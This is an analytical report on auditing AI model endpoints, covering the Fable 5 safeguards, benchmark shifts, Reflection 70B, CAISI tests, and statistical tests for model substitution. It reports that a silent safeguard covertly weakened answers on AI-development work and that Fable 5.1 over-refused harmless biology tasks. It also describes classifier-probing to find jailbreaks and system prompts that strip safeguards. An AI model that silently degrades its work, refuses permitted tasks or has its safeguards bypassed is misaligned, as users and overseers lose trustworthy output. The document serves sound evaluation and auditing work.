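Anthropic originally chose a safeguard that made Fable 5 less effective at helping users develop leading AI models, and it did not tell those users. The safeguard changed how the model worked while it was running, rather than refusing requests or switching to Opus. It targeted work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips.

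Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction would also affect companies willing to break those terms. The restriction would protect Anthropic's commercial lead as well.

The company disclosed the safeguard in section 1.5 of the system card but not in the launch post, which listed only the other three categories and promised to inform users whenever a fallback occurred. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, published on the forum LessWrong the next day, called this omission misleading. In the original section 1.5, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

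Anthropic did have a technical reason for keeping the safeguard invisible, which it explained in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and affect fewer innocent users. The LessWrong post gives the example of researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, who had developed a way to find jailbreaks by repeatedly adjusting prompts according to whether a classifier flagged them. This is much harder if the only sign of being flagged is a slightly worse answer.

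The post also asks why Anthropic had not used secrecy against hacking, where the danger seems greater, if secrecy worked so well. It adds that users can't report mistakes they don't know about. When safeguards were visible, complaints about false positives had helped Anthropic improve its classifiers. Many AI researchers could not tell whether their work counted as developing a leading model, so they had reason to doubt every answer.

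On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and began replacing the safeguard with the same visible fallback to Opus 4.8 that it used for cybersecurity and biology. It recorded the replacement in the system card's changelog for that day and rewrote section 1.5 to describe the new version, dropping the estimate of 0.03 per cent.

Section 7.6, on the model's welfare, still discusses the original safeguard and calls it a "runtime modification" of Claude's capabilities. Early prototypes of the safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and produced what Anthropic describes as apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase signs of distress, so it probably lacked the symptom outsiders would have noticed most easily.

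### Detecting the two kinds of safeguard

When a fallback is visible, evaluators can identify the affected answers, but they may have to look for them. Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log event, not in the answer itself. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026) describes a security test that the company ran through Cursor, a third-party coding tool. The testers saw no sign of a fallback and thought one unlikely given the strong results, but they had not checked thoroughly enough to rule it out.

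When the original safeguard on AI development weakened an answer, the answer still came from Fable 5, under that name and without an error message, so evaluators could not count such answers or exclude them. An evaluator could have suspected a problem if Fable 5 did unexpectedly badly on questions about training AI models, but the model might simply have been weak in that area. Only a comparison with Mythos 5 could have shown which explanation was right.

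Retesting after 11 June would not have settled the matter either, because the replacement safeguard also lowers scores on the questions it flags. There was also hardly any time to retest, since Anthropic withdrew both models on the evening of 12 June after the US government intervened (Lutkus, 2026, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*).

The silent safeguard probably had little effect on general benchmarks. At a rate of 0.03 per cent of requests, it would affect about one question in 3,300. But the rate for all traffic is a poor guide to a specialised test, just as Fable's overall fallback rate was a poor guide to GPQA. FrontierSWE, for example, has only 17 engineering problems, which include designing new optimisers for training models. If the safeguard weakened Fable's work on even one or two of them, the score could have changed noticeably, though nobody has shown that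 this happened.

Anthropic did not aim the safeguard at evaluators, and it announced the policy, although not prominently, before anyone caught it. The episode still shows that a developer can deliberately weaken some of a commercial model's answers without any sign in the reply. Users knew to look for it only because it was described in the system card.

### Different classifiers under the same name

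Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's results on Mercor's own benchmarks before and after the restoration. On APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, the pass rate fell by about 10 points to 54.8 per cent. Mercor attributes this to the classifier, which flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8.

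| Test | June version | July version |
|---|---:|---:|
| APEX-SWE: integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE: observability | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all the loss was in observability, which involves finding faults from a running system's records. Scores on APEX-Agents, which consists of professional-services work, hardly changed. This supports Mercor's explanation, because a weaker underlying model would probably have done worse on everything.

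The size of the drop is harder to explain. The two parts of APEX-SWE average 65.5 per cent in June and 54.8 in July, and Opus 4.8 scored 45.3 per cent on the whole test. If the newly flagged tasks were typical, the classifier would have had to divert

$$\frac{65.5 - 54.8}{65.5 - 45.3} \approx 53\%$$

of them to cause such a fall. It is more likely that Opus did especially badly on the flagged tasks, or that changing models partway through cost something, as may have happened on Terminal-Bench.

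Anthropic had good reason to adjust its safeguards, and Fable 5 still led APEX-SWE afterwards. But a score for "Claude Fable 5" now needs a date, because a customer who read the June result in July would have expected considerably more help with debugging than the product gave.

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, still refused many biology tasks, including harmless ones, according to LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*. On biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost immediately. On LatchBio's other benchmarks, most came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands. In 40 per cent of these later refusals, the model had opened a type of data file common in biology. The safeguards apparently reacted to material that the model found during the task, so an evaluator could not have predicted all the refusals by reading the questions.

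### Retention terms since September

Businesses disliked the retention rule, especially once OpenAI announced that it could monitor for misuse without keeping their data. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes Aaron Levie, head of the cloud storage company Box, who expected Anthropic to change course when it saw the effect on its revenue. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced what Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) called new privacy safeguards for business users.

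The new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, still monitors traffic automatically, but lets customers keep the retained data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, it offered some customers zero data retention with the Fable models.

The retreat that Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* was only partial. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes Fable 5.2 from November, still sets a minimum of 30 days' retention by default. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, a request from an account without retention returns an error unless Anthropic has expressly authorised that customer.

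The temporary exemption also suits evaluators poorly. It covers a customer's "own internal business applications", which does not clearly include testing a model for a public ranking. Anthropic decides who is eligible and can change or withdraw the exemption. An evaluator that wants to protect its questions must therefore ask the company it is about to rank for a discretionary exemption. Before June, it could have used the same zero-retention terms as other approved customers.

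Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could suit evaluators better, because it would let them keep the stored questions themselves. Anthropic would still process the questions on its endpoint and check them with automated systems. ARC Prize already accepts similar exposure under zero data retention.

ARC Prize said in June that it would publish Fable 5's verified scores if it could run the tests without handing over the questions. It objected to the retention rule, not to Anthropic's models in general. In July, it published semi-private results for Claude Opus 5, which the rule does not cover. ARC Prize's results now include all three Fable models.

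| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | — |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.5% | 90.0% | — |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

ARC Prize dates each entry by the model's release, so 9 June is the date Fable 5 was released. The scores must have appeared later, and the newest model on the list dates from 20 November. The list does not give the data terms or say when the scores were published. ARC Prize's policy requires zero data retention, so Anthropic presumably granted it an exemption, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm that.

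## Running the weights independently: Reflection 70B, DeepSeek and endpoint checks

ARC Prize could test the Fable models only under data terms that Anthropic controlled. An evaluator that runs an open-weight model itself avoids this problem, because the developer never receives the questions and cannot change the model during the test. Others can also repeat the test on the same weights, which mattered a great deal with Reflection 70B.

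### Reflection 70B

In early September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the New York start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". He said he had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to check its own reasoning before answering. He published the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

Independent test results contradicted the claim about a day later. VentureBeat (2024) reported that Artificial Analysis had tested the release on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and found that it scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and significantly below Llama 3.1 70B, so the fine-tuning had apparently made the model worse.

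According to The Decoder, Shumer blamed the upload, saying that the files on Hugging Face were a mixture of several models and that the version on his team's own servers did better. He then gave Artificial Analysis access to a private API. The results were impressive but still below the original claims, and Artificial Analysis warned that it could not verify which model it was testing. New weights later appeared on Hugging Face, but they also did significantly worse than the private API.

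These tests showed that the private API performed better than the weights anyone could download, but not why. Some users accused the team of relaying questions to Anthropic's Claude and passing off the answers as Reflection's. They reported that the model sometimes called itself Claude, sometimes skipped the word "Claude", and seemed to split text into tokens differently from a Llama model. The use of Claude's name is weak evidence, because a model trained on Claude's writing might also pick it up. The missing word is more suspicious, since it suggests that a filter was removing it.

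Sahil Chaudhary, founder of Glaive AI, had supplied the training data and run the API on his company's servers. He denied serving any other provider's model. In a follow-up article, VentureBeat (2024) reported that he had published weights, training data, code and new scores about a month after the launch.

| Benchmark | Announced in September | Chaudhary's later score |
|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.9% |
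| GPQA (science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |

Chaudhary attributed the inflated mathematics scores to a bug in the evaluation code. He said he could reproduce some of the odd replies about Claude, and that the team had used neither Claude's API nor a word filter. He also said he had reproduced all but two of the scores, but Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic Labs had worked to host the model, pointed out that at least four had changed. A Reddit user suggested that a month was long enough to train a new model that would give the same odd replies.

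Anyone could use the later release to check the later scores, but not to find out what had been running behind the private API in September. Only server records could settle that, so the accusation of relaying remains unproven. Because the weights were public, people could see within days that the released model did not match the claims, as happened again with Llama 4 Maverick. If HyperWrite had offered only an API, Artificial Analysis would have had a good score and no reason to doubt which model produced it.

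### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), routinely runs downloaded weights. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI had run the weights locally instead of using the vendors' APIs.

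CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI downloaded the models of DeepSeek and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, rather than using either company's API or a third-party host. It warned that tests through those APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. One likely reason is that a host can put its own filters around a model. CAISI wanted to test the models as customers would deploy them on their own servers, without such additions.

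Hosting the models itself also let CAISI keep its private tests from the models' developers. They include sensitive biology questions and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. An American agency would have good reason not to send either to a Chinese company's servers.

The hidden tests considerably changed CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance.

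| Benchmark | Availability of questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 on the two public science tests but 16 or 17 points behind on the two hidden ones. Contamination of the public tests could explain this pattern, but so could a weakness at long or unfamiliar tasks. The second explanation would also fit the model's 14-point deficit on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking challenges, although CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks.

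CAISI still depended on APIs for the American models in the comparison, and reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's through cloud services. In the capability tests for the GLM-5.2 report, it used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. This was a sensible way to measure the models' full abilities, and it avoided the refusals that complicated the scoring of Fable 5. But it required special access, and CAISI had no weights to compare with what the APIs were serving. The companies running those APIs also received the PortBench tasks. If any developer kept and used them, its later models would have an advantage that DeepSeek's and Z.ai's would lack.

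CAISI also has to wait until the weights are public. When it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, the weights were still a few days from release. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run. They based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models. A month later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During such delays, when interest in a new model is usually greatest, an open-weight model is as hard to check as a closed one.

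### The evaluator's own interests

A government evaluator may be independent of the developers and still have an interest in the result. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists representing American interests abroad and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards among CAISI's tasks.

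An evaluator that runs the weights itself still has this interest, and has more ways to act on it. Whoever runs a model chooses its settings, and poor choices can lower its score. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without an answer format that Z.ai recommends. CAISI used the format and disclosed the difference, but a hostile evaluator could have left the format out without disclosing it.

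The best protection is that other people can download the same weights and repeat the public tests. The UK's AISI has done something close to this with its own hacking tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks, which matches CAISI's conclusion, and about level with the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. AISI did not use the developers' own APIs for the open-weight models either. It is a close partner of CAISI, so it is not an ideal check on CAISI's work, but it used different tests and reached a similar result.

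CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged most comparable, on five of seven benchmarks. It reported that no publicly available attack it tried could hijack an agent running on GLM-5.2. Lutnick's rhetoric is a reason to read CAISI's headline claims carefully, but there is little sign that it distorted the measurements.

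The objection is stronger for PortBench, which is private. Outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge whether its tasks favor some models, and it is one of the tests on which Chinese models trail furthest. CAISI has a good reason to keep the tasks secret, but readers then have to trust CAISI much as they would otherwise have to trust the developer.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Most customers can't run a large open-weight model themselves, so they buy access from a hosting company. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis used a set of competition mathematics problems to compare companies hosting OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In a chart that Willison reproduced, median scores range from 80 per cent on Amazon to 93.3 per cent on eight other hosts. Two of those eight, Groq and Microsoft's Azure, had scored lower in an earlier version of the chart.

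A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) turned this kind of comparison into the Endpoint Accuracy Index. For each model, Artificial Analysis runs its own copy of the official weights as a reference deployment, using the numerical precision and server settings the developer recommends. It publishes the commands it used so that others can build the same reference, and it gives the reference and every host the same three tests.

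| Test | Task | Questions | Repeats at launch |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BFCL-500 | Calling software tools | 500 | 3 |
| HLE-250 | Answering difficult expert questions | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Reasoning across long documents | 25 | 10 |

If a host's average accuracy on test $k$ is $e_k$ and the reference's is $r_k$, the host's index score is

$$\frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{e_1}{r_1} + \frac{e_2}{r_2} + \frac{e_3}{r_3}\right),$$

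so a host that matches the reference on every test scores 100 per cent. The average can hide a serious fault. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 per cent on the tool-calling test, compared with 37 per cent for the reference. A host with that fault and no other would still score about 86 per cent overall, although it would be a poor choice for anyone building an agent.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* explains how to decide whether the difference between a host and the reference is more than chance. Each host's score has a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the variation between repeated runs, which combines the uncertainty in the host's results and the reference's. If the interval includes 100 per cent, the host is at parity with the reference.

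Parity means only that the tests did not find a difference. A host with erratic results has a wider interval and can pass more easily than a consistent one. Few repeats also widen the interval. With the Student t method that Artificial Analysis uses, the interval around the average of three runs extends 4.3 standard errors each way, compared with 2.3 for ten runs. The current version runs the long-document test 25 times instead of 10 to narrow the interval. A host can also fall outside the range by chance. If 15 hosts all served the model perfectly, nearly one of them would do so on average.

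The main problem for GLM-5.2 was the limit on output. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and some hosts cut it off before it had finished. The hosts with the lowest limits scored half the reference's result or less on HLE-250. A later comparison, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, puts DeepInfra at 73 per cent of the reference overall and Scaleway at 75, while the other hosts with scores range from 93 to 100. Quantization alone probably does not explain DeepInfra's low score. DeepInfra, the cheapest host, served a version with four bits per weight, but Nebius also served a four-bit version and scored 100 per cent.

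The tool-calling failures on gpt-oss-120b came from how hosts read the model's output. To use a tool, a model writes a request in a set format, which the host's software must convert into a structured command. If the software misreads the request, the test marks a correct decision as wrong. At some hosts the model also did far less reasoning at the same effort setting, and some hosts' input limits were too short for the long documents. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed Google Vertex at 78 per cent, Together AI at 81 and the other 13 hosts between 90 and 104.

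An evaluator that ranked gpt-oss-120b through the weakest of these hosts could therefore underrate it by about a fifth, even if everyone involved acted honestly.

The hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro did better. Most were at parity with the reference, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it. The result for DeepSeek's endpoint is the most relevant to model substitution, because it compares a developer's endpoint with the weights the developer published. Artificial Analysis found no sign that DeepSeek was serving a weaker copy. DeepSeek could still have given special treatment to an account it recognised as an evaluator's, though ordinary customers could run the same tests from their own accounts.

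### Hardware, mistakes and closed models

A reference deployment can require a lot of hardware. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Even at four bits each, they would fill the memory of ten H100s, and the model would need more memory to process input. For Meta's Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis used 16 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Evaluators can rent such machines, as CAISI does, but a small university group might struggle to pay for repeated runs.

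An evaluator that runs the weights itself can also make the mistakes a host could make. Artificial Analysis had to patch the software that reads Muse Spark Open's tool calls, and it has corrected the answers to two questions in its long-document test. A mistake in the reference distorts every host's score. A host that scores above 100 per cent may have been lucky, or it may have configured the model better than Artificial Analysis did.

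CAISI checks its own setup by rerunning public benchmarks and comparing its scores with the developer's published ones. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026. This is a good way to catch a broken installation, but not contamination, which would raise both CAISI's scores and the developer's.

Even a correct setup may differ from what customers use. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at eight bits per weight instead of sixteen because it inferred from an OpenRouter listing that Z.ai served that version to its own users. A developer's app may also include filters, a system prompt or web search, none of which come with the weights, so a self-hosted score is a better guide to the model than to the app.

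Evaluators can still run statistical tests on the answers from a closed model's endpoint, but they have no copy of the model of their own to compare those answers with.

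## Checking a closed endpoint from outside

An evaluator without a copy of a closed model can still repeat its tests from a second account under another name. Artificial Analysis calls this its mystery shopper policy. Its founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, described the policy in Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026) and acknowledged that a developer who gives them a private endpoint may serve a different model there from the public one. Artificial Analysis therefore registers accounts that don't use its own domain and runs both its capability and speed tests through them.

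The founders tell developers about the policy and say none has objected, because every developer wants to know that its competitors can't manipulate the results either. Announcing the policy probably makes it more effective, because a developer that gave known evaluators a better model would know it risked being exposed by a customer it couldn't identify.

### Known and anonymous accounts

If the known account scores clearly higher than the anonymous one, the developer is treating the two differently. The reason may be innocent, such as a higher rate limit or safeguards that the developer has relaxed for the evaluator. Equal scores make a large advantage for the known account unlikely, but they would also appear if the developer had weakened the model for everybody or had recognised both accounts.

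Benchmark questions can reveal that an anonymous account belongs to an evaluator, because many are public and a developer could check incoming prompts against them. Private questions work better until the evaluator sends them from its known account, since the developer may then have them in its logs. The anonymous run should therefore come first. Even then, hundreds of prompts in one template look unusual, so it would help to vary the wording and spread the run over several days.

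Cost and identity checks also make anonymous testing harder. METR uses tokens that developers provide, and ARC Prize accepts API credits. A developer knows which account it gave the credits to, so an evaluator has to use its own money for an anonymous run. A test like ARC-AGI-3 could cost another $17,000 or more. Some services also require the developer's approval. OpenAI's cybersecurity models behave differently for approved organisations, and an anonymous account would get the stricter version, so a lower score from that account would be weak evidence of cheating.

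Zero data retention also needs approval, so an anonymous account normally has to accept the default retention terms. ARC Prize could not use such an account for its semi-private tasks without breaking its own policy. An evaluator with a similar policy has to choose between hiding its identity and protecting its questions.

Before a release, there is no public endpoint that the evaluator can test through an anonymous account. The evaluator can only repeat the test after release, when the first score may already have shaped opinion, as OpenAI's early o3 scores did.

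### The number of questions needed

Small differences between accounts are expensive to detect. Suppose a model answers a fraction $p$ of questions correctly, and the evaluator wants to notice a drop of $d$. The number of questions each account needs is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop. For a model with 70 per cent accuracy and a drop of 5 points, $n$ is about 1,300.

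A developer's changes or a server fault may affect only some requests. If a fifth of requests go to a model that is 5 points worse, the overall score falls by 1 point. Because the number of questions needed is proportional to $1/d^2$, detecting that drop takes 25 times as many questions as detecting a 5-point drop, or about 33,000 per account.

Sending both accounts the same questions helps because differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose the model always solves 60 per cent of the questions, never solves 20 per cent, and solves the other 20 per cent half the time. Its accuracy is still 70 per cent, but only the last group adds random variation, so the term $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.21 to $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$.

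| Share of requests altered | Fall in overall score | Answers per account, different questions | Answers per account, same questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 5 points | 1,300 | 310 |
| Half | 2.5 points | 5,300 | 1,250 |
| A fifth | 1 point | 33,000 | 7,800 |

Even the last figure would mean asking each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions about 40 times from each account, which would hardly look like ordinary use.

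Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes. The problem went undetected for weeks, although at its peak it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A general test is very unlikely to detect a rarer alteration. Anthropic estimated that its silent safeguard on Fable 5 would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic. If the safeguard had made every affected answer wrong, an evaluator would have needed to put about 75 million questions to each of two accounts, one affected and one not, to detect it. A test focused on AI model development would have needed far fewer, but the evaluator would first have had to suspect that the safeguard affected that topic.

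### Comparing the text of the answers

A benchmark score measures whether a model's answers are right, not how the model worded them. Two models with the same score may write quite differently, so tests for model substitution compare the text itself.

*Model Equality Testing* treated this as a standard statistical problem: whether two samples come from the same distribution. In its main experiments, the auditor has 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collects an average of 10 replies per prompt from the endpoint and from a trusted copy. It measures the similarity $k(y,y')$ of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If $P$ is the trusted copy's distribution of replies and $Q$ is the endpoint's, the distance between them is

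$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

If the same model produced both sets, a reply resembles those in the other set as much as those in its own, and the distance between the sets is close to zero. The auditor can estimate how large a distance could arise by chance by shuffling the replies between the two sets many times and recalculating the distance each time.

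With about 250 replies from each side, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent against quantized and watermarked versions of five open-weight models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its model's text. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it caught every swap between unrelated models, but it caught some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three quarters of the time.

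The researchers then audited 31 endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Together AI's passed every one. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

A flagged endpoint is not necessarily worse than the original. On a programming benchmark, differences in text explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the accuracy gaps between providers. An evaluator can therefore use the test to detect that an endpoint differs from the original, but not to work out how many points the difference adds or removes in a ranking.

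### The rank-based uniformity test

A dishonest provider could notice that someone is sending each prompt ten times, then route those requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, avoids this pattern by sending each prompt only once.

The auditor takes 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and gets one reply to each from the endpoint. It also generates 100 replies per prompt by running the authentic model on its own machine. Then it scores every reply by how predictable its tokens are. At each step the authentic model ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply. A lower score means a more predictable reply.

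For each prompt, the auditor finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local ones. If $b$ local replies have lower scores and $t$ have exactly the same score, the endpoint's position is

$$u = \frac{b + Vt}{100},$$

where $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks the ties. If the endpoint serves the authentic model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the 100 values of $u$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model will tend to make them bunch together.

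To measure the bunching, the auditor sorts the 100 values from lowest to highest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

$$W = \frac{1}{1200} + \sum_{k=1}^{100}\left(u_k - \frac{k - 0.5}{100}\right)^2,$$

where $u_k$ is the $k$-th smallest value. The sum compares each value with the position it would have in a perfectly even spread. The auditor concludes that the models differ if an authentic endpoint would produce so large a statistic less than 5 per cent of the time.

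The researchers tested this on endpoints that mixed genuine replies with replies from a quantized copy, and compared it with the Model Equality test. Each test had 100 API calls per trial. The table shows the average detection rate as the share of substituted replies rises from 0% to 100%.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
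| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The tests allow false alarms 5 per cent of the time, so a test that could detect nothing would still score about 0.05. Neither test, therefore, could detect the 8-bit version of Gemma. They did much better when the provider had secretly added a system prompt that removed the model's safeguards, and the rank-based test scored above 0.85 in all six of those cases.

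The researchers also tested commercial hosts. The Model Equality test flagged Hugging Face's copy of Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank-based test rarely did. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. When the researchers restored it, the share of trials flagged fell to 21 per cent. An evaluator that published the first result would have accused Hugging Face over a formatting difference.

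The researchers have not tested the method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Such a provider could try to predict which prompts would expose the cheaper model and send only those to the genuine one.

An auditor can save queries by checking the evidence after every reply and stopping once it is strong enough. In *Betting against the simulator* (2026), the best test of this kind needed 23 to 50 queries to detect a provider that sent part of its traffic, in most cases 30 per cent, to a substitute model. That test started with a good guess about the substitute. Tests that had to learn during the audit took 36 to 218 queries. These numbers are far smaller than the thousands in the benchmark calculation because the two models' replies differed a great deal, even though many replies from both might have been correct.

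Substitution is still harder to detect when only some replies are replaced. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested for a relay (a company that passes requests on to someone else's model) that swaps models partway through a conversation. After eight turns, its test caught every relay that replaced all later replies, nearly 80 per cent of those that replaced half, and only about 35 per cent of those that replaced a quarter.

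### Numerical noise and honest settings

An auditor could compare an endpoint's log probabilities with those of the authentic model and look for small discrepancies. This seems more precise than comparing text, but log probabilities also differ slightly between genuine copies of the same model.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Chauvin and colleagues cite work from Thinking Machines Lab that traces the run-to-run variation in models' answers to this effect. The rounding differences usually have no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too.

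*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that methods based on log probabilities do not work in real services because of this variation. An auditor has to tolerate differences as large as the ordinary noise, and a good 8-bit copy of a model may differ from the original by less than that. The paper also finds that text-based tests need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. It calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends secure hardware instead.

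Honest providers may also add variation by using a different temperature, discouraging repetition, or adding their own system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish these choices from partial substitution, in which a substitute answers some of the requests. Changing the settings tends to shift all the replies a little, whereas a substitute produces individual replies that remain odd under any reasonable setting. The test therefore concentrates on the oddest replies instead of the average.

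Cai and colleagues are right if the auditor needs proof that holds up against a provider determined to cheat with a nearly identical model, but their verdict is too sweeping for cruder substitutions. Several later tests reliably caught a different or much cheaper model, the kind of substitution most likely to change a model's rank. Log probabilities can still help auditors monitor one endpoint over time. In Chauvin and colleagues' experiments on small open-weight models, a method that tracked log probabilities detected changes at least as well as any text-based method, though only a fraction of public endpoints provide them.

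### References for closed models

Most of these tests need the authentic weights, because the auditor needs a reference for how the genuine model behaves before it can call a reply suspicious. Artificial Analysis builds its Endpoint Accuracy Index on such a reference. For a closed model, the auditor has to compare replies with those from the developer's official endpoint, another account, or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

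*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the official endpoint to check relays. The method relies on facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. All models know common facts, and no model answers consistently about very obscure ones, but for some questions in between, one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while others answer differently.

To build a test, the auditor asks the official endpoint to propose questions about obscure facts with numerical answers, then asks each question again under slightly different settings and keeps those with stable answers. In trials with four models, each model later repeated 84 to 93 per cent of its own recorded answers, while other models gave the same answers 44 to 79 per cent of the time. The auditor then puts the questions to the relay and counts disagreements. If the official endpoint disagrees with its earlier answers at most 15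 per cent of the time, the chance that the genuine model would disagree on at least 30 of 100 questions is below one in a thousand.

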